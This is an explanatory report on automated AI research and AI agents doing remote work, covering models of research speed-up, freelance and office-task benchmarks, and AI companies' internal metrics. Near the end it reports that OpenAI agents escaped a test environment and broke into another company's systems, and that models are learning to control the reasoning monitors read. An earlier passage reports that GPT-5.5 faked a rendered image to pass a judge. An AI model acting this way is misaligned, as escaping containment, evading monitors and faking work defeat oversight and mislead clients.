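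The dispute over σ is therefore largely about whether tests on small or old models reveal what will work on the newest one. History gives some support to the pessimists. By Aschenbrenner's figures, a leading company's research staff grew about tenfold in four years, while the compute used for training rose several thousandfold. If experiment compute also rose 5,000-fold, and σ was 0.5 with equal weights, research input would have risen 20-fold. A 100-fold rise in compute would have been enough for an 18-fold increase. The companies would have wasted nearly all the extra chips, which is hard to believe when they were competing to buy them. So either labour and raw compute replace each other more easily than that, or the extra chips went into larger experiments, as in the second version.

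Among the optimists, Chan and colleagues thought further research could plausibly improve extrapolation from small training runs to large ones, but they called the evidence on compute mixed and asked for more data. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time improvement in extrapolation does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, the copies would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, learning the same things from smaller and smaller tests.

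### Work that can't happen all at once

More chips would not remove every limit on research. In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, studied how much research can usefully happen at the same time. His July summary, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), compares research with ordinary production. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least make the same goods twice, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one idea.

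The growth equation of 2025 allows for duplicated effort, but it still implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. His example is doubling the productivity of a factory that builds robots. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process.

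Trammell therefore proposed that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", meaning the tools for dividing work and combining the results. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. Trammell thinks such tools have mostly kept up in the past, when the number of researchers grew slowly. They may not keep up if that number jumps a million-fold.

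He distinguished three cases. If the ceiling on parallel work rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, nothing changes. If it rises more slowly, but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it only just keeps up with that difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Chan and colleagues calculated an example in which progress becomes ten times faster in 17 months, which shows how sensitive the timetable is. The table uses their values for the growth equation and assumes that the ceiling limits research from the first day.

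| Rise in the ceiling for each doubling of software quality | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.8 times | 88% | 35 months |
| 1.65 times | 100% | Never |

A ceiling that rises a tenth less than it needs to would double the wait, and nobody has measured how fast it rises.

Trammell gave two reasons why AI research has such a ceiling. The first is that experiments have what he calls serial depth, meaning that some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run in parallel, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. The second is that researchers cannot test every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible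 models, far too many to store, let alone test.

The other reason is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Copies of one model have advantages over people in doing this, and Trammell expects these to bring a large one-time rise in the ceiling. But the copies have similar biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects companies will eventually be able to make their AI researchers more varied than a human team.

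The available experiments are small. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared one "laboratory" of AI agents, which wrote 40 papers in sequence, with three laboratories that wrote 40 each at the same time. The single laboratory reached 78.2% accuracy for $92. The three reached 79.8% for about $280 and passed the intermediate milestones sooner. The difference of 1.6 percentage points is small enough that another run might reverse it.

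A model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, described in *Does AI speed up research?*, suggests why identical copies add so little. It compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks all the apples up to a certain height, leaving none within reach of a second robot of the same height. By this measure, agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work. The analogy implies that the 100 million copies would need to be able to find harder improvements, because their number alone would add little.

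Trammell proposed a direct test in which researchers give larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much they achieve in a fixed time. The test would show where extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination software moves that point. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, partly because each copy can also become more intelligent, but he objects to forecasts of its date that leave out the ceiling.

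### The time between rounds of research

Serial work also limits how quickly one AI can build the next. Ord considered what happens if the generation time, the length of one trip around the research loop, has a minimum. Suppose each round of research doubles the quality of the software, the first round takes three months, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before. If no round can take less than one month, the rounds reach that minimum after 11 rounds, or about 21 months, and software quality then doubles every month.

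Ord thinks some minimum of this kind is likely. The loops that could improve AI differ greatly in length. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades, a better method for the main training run takes months, and an agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds. The fastest loops cover only a small part of the work, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

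He described a plausible course for an explosion in which rounds have a minimum length. Progress starts at the steady exponential pace of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as software approaches its limits. An observer who extrapolated from the period of acceleration would expect far too much progress.

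The faster exponential could still be extremely fast. In the example above, monthly doublings improve software about 4,000-fold a year, or 3.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs), about seven times Aschenbrenner's starting pace. His 5 OOMs in a year would need a doubling every 22 days. Ord stresses that a plain tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of human progress each year and bring many of the same dangers.

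His analysis also implies that an explosion is harder to recognise. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but a curve that continued the pattern would never reach infinity. Measurements over a limited period therefore can't settle how an explosion will end. He suggested that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

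*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a model that includes a delay. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on whether AI's contribution to research makes up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The delay affects how soon the change becomes visible, so a company with long rounds could pass the threshold before its results showed it. In the same model, limits on parallel work and coordination can take effect before the delay does.

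### Training runs that take months

Chan and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes three months or more. If automated researchers worked at ten times the human pace but each run still took three months, a company could train only four generations of models in a year. Each run would use the methods known on its first day, so by the end its algorithms would be more than 1 OOM behind the newest ones.

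Aschenbrenner's remedy is to use a tenfold algorithmic gain to shorten the training run, which would cut it from three months to about nine days. The company has to use gains this way only once, because later runs can also take nine days and use all further gains to make the model more capable.

Adding chips can also shorten a run, but only up to a point, because training adjusts the weights in many small steps and each step needs the weights from the previous one.

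Companies can also avoid a long training run altogether by improving an existing model through further training on specific skills, better tools and better surrounding software. Improvements that let a model run on less computing power help even sooner, because companies can run more copies as soon as engineers install them. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far any of these methods could go. Even so, training time looks like a weaker limit than experiment compute, because a company can avoid much of it by using the gains that automated research is supposed to produce.

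### Tasks that AI still can't do

These limits apply after AI has taken over a researcher's whole job. If some tasks still need people, those tasks also limit the pace, as Davidson argued in 2023, but that limit rises as AI automates more of the work. If the share of work left to people halved every year, the possible gain in speed would double every year.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) formalized this idea in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model economy, advances in one kind of research speed up others. For example, better software speeds up research on chips, and better chips speed up research on software. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind. They found that growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops, one between kinds of research and one through output, together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding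 new ideas, and that hard-to-automate tasks don't change this if automation spreads fast enough.

In their simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Because the stock of chips can grow in this model, scarce compute would delay an explosion but might not prevent it. Six years is longer than Aschenbrenner's one year but may still be too short, since Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. They also point out that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks will hold back the rest.

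### The strength of the loop in 2026

Several of these researchers, including Whitfill, Wu, Halperin and Trammell, worked with Cunningham, Althoff and others on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), which estimates how close AI had come to sustaining its own acceleration. The paper defines the threshold as the point where progress would speed up even if the number of people and the amount of compute stopped growing. They measured ability with an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. By their calculation, AI crosses the threshold if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

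They estimated a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on the speed-ups that engineers at AI companies reported. The loop was therefore not yet strong enough, but the figure had been rising, and they did not rule out that it would soon cross the threshold. The estimate is rough because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and faster coding is only part of faster research.

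Cunningham and colleagues asked the companies to publish numbers that would improve the estimate, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Knowing how spending is divided would also help estimate σ, since Whitfill and Wu had to guess the division for every company except OpenAI.

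They also warned that AI might become very good at the narrow skills that improve algorithms while improving more slowly at most other work, so progress in the wider economy would lag behind. The research loop could also weaken if the AI copies began to outnumber the experiments available to them, so a company could pass the 15% threshold and later fall back below it.

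## AI agents tested on remote jobs, 2025 to 2026

The automated AI researcher could arrive years before the drop-in remote worker if AI became very good at improving algorithms but stayed mediocre at other office work. From 2025, testers gave agents real remote work to find out how close AI was to becoming a drop-in remote worker. Matthew Barnett, then writing for Epoch AI, had just estimated what such a worker would be worth.

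### The value of automating remote work

In Epoch AI's newsletter in January 2025, Barnett defined remote work as anything a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every task in the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and it classed about 34% of them as remote. An earlier study had concluded that people could do 37% of American jobs from home, but it was meant to find out which jobs could continue in a pandemic. Barnett found far fewer fully remote jobs, with all five of the most important tasks remote in only 13% of occupations. Much of the work a drop-in remote worker could do therefore belongs to jobs that also need someone on site.

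To estimate the effect on output, Barnett used the formula that Whitfill and Wu would later apply to labour and experiment compute. His two inputs are remote work, R, and in-person work, N:

output = (0.34 × R^s + 0.66 × N^s)^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ

R and N both start at 1. Barnett raised R by a factor of 100 to 1,000 to represent AI workers, and assumed that half of the displaced people would move to in-person jobs, which raises N to about 1.26. If σ is 0.5, output rises about 1.9-fold, and adding more remote work can't raise it much further. If σ is 10, output rises about 31-fold when R is 100 and about 300-fold when R is 1,000. Barnett summarized the two cases as a doubling and a more than tenfold increase, and thought the second was more likely.

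The choice of σ therefore decides the answer, and Barnett's main evidence for a high value was the pandemic. In 2020 about a third of American workers switched to working remotely. GDP fell about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected, and part of the fall came from people who had stopped working altogether. He argued that GDP should have fallen much further if the economy needed remote and in-person work in fixed proportions. Fitting the formula to American data since 2008 gave a σ of 12.9, which he told readers to take "with a huge grain of salt". He also cited a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled labour replaces unskilled labour, which suggested a σ of perhaps 4. The low figure of 0.5 came from studies of food and other goods, which are poor substitutes for each other.

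The pandemic is a poor test of σ, which measures whether a country with vastly more accounting could make do with fewer bricklayers. An accountant who worked from home did the same accounts as before, so the data show that people could do many tasks from either place. Barnett recognized that a large share of tasks might have been remote all along, and replied that AI could then replace more work, so the gains would still be very large. They would be larger, but still limited. If half of all work were remote and σ were 0.5, his calculation would give a threefold rise in output.

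A published reply to Barnett added that the tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move, and that government spending had supported output. Its main objection was that a σ measured from small changes may not hold for a thousandfold change. The critic modeled an economy with two kinds of firm, accountants and bricklayers. Both use remote and in-person work, in different proportions, and neither can easily substitute one for the other. Customers can easily switch between the two firms' products, so the economy's overall σ starts at about 10. As remote work becomes abundant, in-person work limits both firms, and in one version output stops growing at about 2.3 times its original level. In another version, with nearly the same starting σ, output rises 50-fold because almost all resources move into accounting. Data from the present economy can't distinguish the two versions.

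Barnett's larger figures also need enough chips to run tens of billions of digital workers. A later estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is that the memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on a leading model, or billions on efficient open models. Working around the clock at a human pace, 171 million agents would do the work of about 720 million people with 40-hour weeks. Remote work could therefore become automatable well before there was enough hardware for a tenfold expansion.

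### The three ingredients by late 2026

Aschenbrenner thought a slightly improved GPT-4 might be enough once it had longer thinking, computer use and onboarding. The models of 2026 are far better than that, but progress on the three additions has been uneven.

Longer thinking has advanced the most. The training method behind o1 has steadily lengthened the tasks that models can finish, which METR tracks as "time horizons". In MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR, a model works alone for weeks of running time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. By July 2026 the best model had scored 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A model does far more work in a week than a person does, so the tasks are longer than Aschenbrenner's definition requires. They are easier in another way, because the model has an existing program that shows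 exactly what the new one should do.

Agents are still poor at noticing their own mistakes. Testers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, found that agents were too optimistic about their own work. The testers got better results by adding a second agent that opened the files, compared them with the client's instructions and sent the work back for revision. Aschenbrenner had hoped that models would learn to check and revise their own work.

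AI agents were still unreliable at using computers at the start of 2026. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho described asking agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's newsletter and website, a task that takes him about two hours. Claude could not copy and paste the whole text. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the draft to more than ten thousand subscribers.

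Progress since then has been quick. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks in ordinary desktop software, and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. The score gives credit for partly finished tasks, which a person would still have to finish, so the share of tasks that GPT-6 Astra completed is probably lower. The score also covers only tasks that don't need the internet, and most remote jobs need it.

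Onboarding has improved mainly through reading and note-taking, neither of which changes the model's weights. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding one of eight similar passages in a text of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model can keep notes when its context window fills up and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

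Learning from experience is a separate skill, and the evidence on it is mixed. Epoch AI has models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, and in July 2026 it saw little sign that they improved with practice. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, so it can evidently work out a new environment quickly. But the puzzles don't measure whether a model would be better at a job in the third month than in the first, as an employee has to be.

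### Paid freelance projects

An agent can have all three abilities and still do poor work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested for this with projects that clients had paid for. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They started with 550 projects and ended with 240, each with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music, web games and data analysis. They took the professionals a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

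An agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver the finished work. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the majority accepts the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. The judges agreed with one another about 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Freelancers had earned $1,720 for those six, out of $143,991 for all the projects, so they were mostly small jobs. GPT-5 reached 1.7%. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video to a client who had asked for eight minutes, and in some sets of architectural images the house changed from one view to the next. The agents succeeded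 mainly at audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The first published score for Fable 5 was 16.1%, but it covered only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Models released since July, including GPT-6 Astra, may well do better.

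Part of the rise came from better testing conditions. The first agents had an hour for each project, and their computers lacked much of the software they needed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original budget as $30 a project. The agents of July 2026 had 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics chip when needed, a critic agent and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. But the testers had already extended the time limit and added software for Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only 3.75%. Most of the later improvement therefore probably came from the models, and some from the critic and the bigger budgets.

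If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every project, all 240 attempts would cost $36,000. With a score of 15.8%, it would replace about $23,000 of freelance work at average prices, so a client who tried the agent first on every project would lose money, even before the cost of checking the results. Most attempts cost less than the limit, though, and a client who knew which projects suited the agent could save a lot. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

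In the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's way of measuring progress, a table of thinking time from minutes to months that treated longer jobs as harder. Agents still cannot transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which are quick tasks for a skilled person, but current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Longer thinking helps with a large programming job, while transcribing music requires better audio perception.

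The index also leaves out much of what the 2024 drop-in remote worker was supposed to do, such as answering coworkers' messages. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs on a team, such as project management. They also excluded work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results.

### Office tasks and Epoch AI's own work

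AI does much better on OpenAI's GDPval. Its designers picked 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on computers, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP, and had experts write 30 tasks for each. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager has to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment that meets international standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a human expert's and choose the better one or call it a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%.

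Ho thought such results had little to do with his own job, and tried giving agents three of his tasks that month. Besides the publishing chore, he asked Claude Code to rebuild a web page that runs one of Epoch AI's economic models. The page worked but gave the wrong numbers. He also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article from data he supplied, and gave it about forty comments over two rounds, much as his colleagues would. The draft still had so many small errors that he preferred to start again. For each task, he gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of doing it well by the end of 2026, and an even chance by a date between late 2027 and early 2029.

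Epoch AI turned the experiment into a regular test, with tasks such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. In October 2026 it gave 11 of them to six models (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant background and use the company's tools, and staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the points on the scoring rubric (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) tested newer models in November for the article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six, which included the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of ability, met the standard for an employee.

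The result applies most directly to research organizations that write for the public. Still, Epoch AI's staff work on computers, write down much of what they do and know AI well, so their jobs should be among the easier ones for an AI remote worker to take over.

### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Tasks | Average human time | Standard | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, written by experts | 7 hours | Experts prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | 74%, February 2026 |
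| Epoch AI's work tasks | 11 of its own in October | Not stated | The standard for staff | 65% of the points, October 2026; no model met the standard in November |
| APEX-Agents | 480, in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | An AI judge checks the answer against a rubric | 30%, February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 paid freelance projects | 29 hours | A client would accept the work | 15.8%, July 2026 |

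Partial credit explains some of the gap. A model can collect two-thirds of the points on every task without finishing one to a professional standard. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that Claude Fable 5 led another test, of 91 knowledge-work tasks, but fully solved only 3% of them. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from comparing several documents. A busy manager is much more likely to overlook the stronger models' errors.

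Scores also depend on the format of the work. GDPval asks mostly for research and writing, which language models do best. The Remote Labor Index needs results that a judge can inspect by eye or ear, so it includes a lot of video, 3D design and audio. Agents are weak at this work partly because of their tools. Photoshop and some other standard programs don't run on the Linux computers that the testers used, and an agent that used a separate video generator was limited by that program's trouble with lettering. A score of 15.8% therefore understates what agents can do for an office that works in documents and spreadsheets.

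GDPval errs in the other direction, since it gives the worker exactly the information each task requires. Brand and Burnham pointed out that an employee has to look for that information among irrelevant files and know the company's policies. APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor, imitates this with folders full of unrelated projects. Models scored much lower on it than on GDPval, even though its tasks take people two hours on average and GDPval's take seven. The comparison is only suggestive, because Mercor also revised the tasks to make them harder for models. Agents cannot ask questions partway through a task in GDPval, APEX-Agents or the Remote Labor Index.

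AI judges can also make errors. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until its results matched human judgements of older models. But it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had faked a realistic picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, a kind of computer use that agents still do badly.

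Researchers also disagree about which work to test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, since many tasks can't justify the price of a leading model. Their test covers 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. This is a sensible way to track what companies will pay for, but a poor test for the drop-in remote worker, which has to handle ordinary jobs too.

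Brand and Burnham expected that even top scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would make AI a better assistant for separate tasks, not a replacement for whole jobs. They expected people to spend more time planning, delegating and checking. This is the most reasonable reading of the scores so far, because agents do many pieces of remote work at a professional level but there is only weak evidence that they can do a whole remote job.

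### Evidence on the sonic boom

Surveys from 2026 can test the first part of Aschenbrenner's sonic boom claim, that firms would struggle to adapt to half-finished agents. In July 2026, Ipsos (2026) polled American adults for Epoch AI, including 1,106 with jobs. One in five of those workers said AI now handled at least one task they used to give to a colleague or contractor, according to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). Among people who perform a given task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25% for record keeping to 57% for the task where AI use was most common.

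Workers used AI for individual tasks rather than whole jobs, and the gains were modest. In a government survey described in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about a third of the people who used AI at work said it saved them one or two hours. The most common uses were looking up information, writing messages and documents, and coming up with ideas. Fewer people used AI for customer support or logistics, where a firm would have to connect it to its own systems. Both surveys rely on what workers remember and choose to report.

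If AI can substitute for remote staff, the effect should appear early in freelance work, because clients can switch to AI without dismissing anyone. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns its money from freelancing, so both have reasons to prefer this conclusion to a finding that AI is replacing freelancers. The conclusion is still consistent with an automation rate of 16%.

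Programming gives the best view of what happens when agents become very good at one part of a job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not keep pace either. A 30% rise in releases is consistent with coding being a little over a third of the work, assuming that 180% more activity means coding goes 2.8 times as fast and that everything else takes as long as before. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and getting it approved.

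This supports the first half of Aschenbrenner's claim, that partial automation yields much less than its raw abilities suggest. It also hints at the jump that might follow, since a worker who could also review and test would remove most of the remaining delay. But such a worker can't make customers want more software, and the flat downloads suggest demand was already a limit. The jump would be larger in work with unmet demand.

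### The bet on 2027

*Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* is a play-money prediction market run by Mowshowitz. It pays out if, by December 24, 2027, the public knows that some organization has created something roughly equivalent to the worker in *Situational Awareness*, even if only for internal use. If Aschenbrenner says whether this has happened, his answer will settle the market. Otherwise Mowshowitz will judge. In September 2024 the price implied a 54% chance.

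The terms don't specify error rates, supervision or cost, which the original definition also left out. One trader asked whether they required a public demonstration, a service that anyone could rent, or the replacement of half of all knowledge workers. Another put the chance at about 60% but would have lowered it to about 50% if Mowshowitz were the only judge, since Aschenbrenner has some incentive to confirm his own forecast.

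The freelance scores are the yes side's best argument. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best agent's ratio of successes to failures rose about sevenfold. Two more such rises would take until about the end of 2027 and bring the score to roughly 90%. That extrapolation uses two points and assumes that the last projects are no harder to automate than the first, which is doubtful for work such as transcribing music. The no side can point to Epoch AI's staff, who would not yet accept any model as a colleague, and to Ho, who in February expected some of his tasks to remain unautomated into 2028 or later. If an agent could do nearly every freelance project by the end of 2027 but still couldn't work on a team, the answer would depend on how Aschenbrenner or Mowshowitz interprets "roughly".

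## Automated research inside AI companies, 2025 to 2026

The prediction market's rules would count a remote worker that one organization built only for its own use. The automated AI researcher will very likely appear that way first, inside the company that builds it. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set target dates of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Over the following year, the leading companies also began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI was doing.

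### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had met the first target. It defined a "research intern" as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still chose the research priorities, judged the ideas and results, and decided whether to scale up or release a system.

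Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The definition is also easier to satisfy than Anthropic's 2024 standard of an entry-level researcher, because a new employee has to turn vague problems into well-defined tasks, while OpenAI's intern is given tasks that are already well defined. OpenAI's most specific figure on success is for shorter tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the word "intern", since interns need supervision too, but it is weak evidence for the claim about tasks of a few days.

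OpenAI described the second target only loosely, as an automated researcher that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) took it to mean a system that sets its own research questions and needs less human input. On Aschenbrenner's slower schedule, AI does more than 90% of a researcher's job in 2027/28 and the whole job a year later. A system that met OpenAI's target under human supervision would fit the first stage.

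The date depends on safety as well as ability. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted research on its Astra models because they might have critical hacking abilities, and the computing power going to them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers shifted work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to be increasingly limited by confidence in monitoring, because models are learning to control the written reasoning that monitors read.

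### What 3.1 agent-workdays measure

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The figure measures running time, so Kahn misread it when he reported more than three days of research output for each day that people worked. Jungco (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that 3.1 eight-hour days equal 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, added up over all the agents and subagents running in parallel.

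Agents' total running time can overstate how much human work they replace, because it includes nights spent watching a training run and counts the hours of three subagents separately even when they try the same fix. OpenAI found that monitoring runs was one of the uses that grew most in 2026. Running time can also understate the work replaced, since an agent may do a day's programming in an hour. Converting running time into researchers replaced would require knowing how long a person would have taken, whether anyone would have done the work by hand, and how much time people spent directing and checking the agents.

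Spending probably also overstates how much useful work AI does. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 had cost $1 to $10 for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, $600 a day would buy work that takes a person 60 to 600 hours, giving the median researcher the output of at least seven full-time assistants. OpenAI did not report gains close to that size. Newer models may cost more per task, but much of the gap is probably low-value work that researchers delegate because doing so is easy. Estimates of the AI workforce based on tokens are likely to be too high for the same reason.

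OpenAI's other figures are closer to research itself. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, though the supply of chips had also grown a lot. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, using Epoch AI's list, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Owen's interviewees had expected in 2024 that planning would lag.

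### Measurements at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It passed 90% in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in October. The share can't rise much further, and it covers only coding.

Anthropic's second measure is the share of research and development work that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. It was under 1% in February 2026, 1% in March and 26% in August. Anthropic estimated it with ratings from its own models. If those ratings consistently overstate Claude's share, the level is too high, but the rise would still be real. By Davidson's rule, automating 26% of the work should multiply output by at least 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, and at most about 2.5.

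Google DeepMind drew a different conclusion from similar facts. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that AI was writing most of the company's production code but that the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment. Then, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

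Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help may be what keeps the pace of progress steady, and that help would not be visible in a flat trend. The October report deserves more weight on whether progress is accelerating, because it compared the company's progress with its own past.

| Company | Measure | Latest figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agent running time per human workday | 3.1 workdays, August 2026 | Whether the work was useful |
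| Anthropic | Code that Claude wrote | Over 90%, September 2026 | Everything except coding |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude led | 26%, August 2026 | How much each piece of work mattered |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88%, October 2026 | Help with choosing and planning research |

### From more code to faster research

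Anthropic also counts how much code each person contributes. In the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the daily average of 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research that represents. His simplest model is

increase in a researcher's output = (increase in code)^β

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With β at one half, the answer is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The model assumes that AI gives no help with anything but code.

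Kwa found that the result hardly depends on how easily code replaces the other parts of research. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 2. If code is a poor substitute, researchers have shifted their time to other work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding at least 20 times faster, which frees a great deal of time. If code is a good substitute, researchers now spend most of the day coding, and AI may have made it only five times faster.

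The assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be is weak. In an early METR trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after correcting for this and for the likelihood that AI speeds up unimportant code the most. He also thinks people use AI to write programs they would never have written by hand, some of them barely useful. His central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

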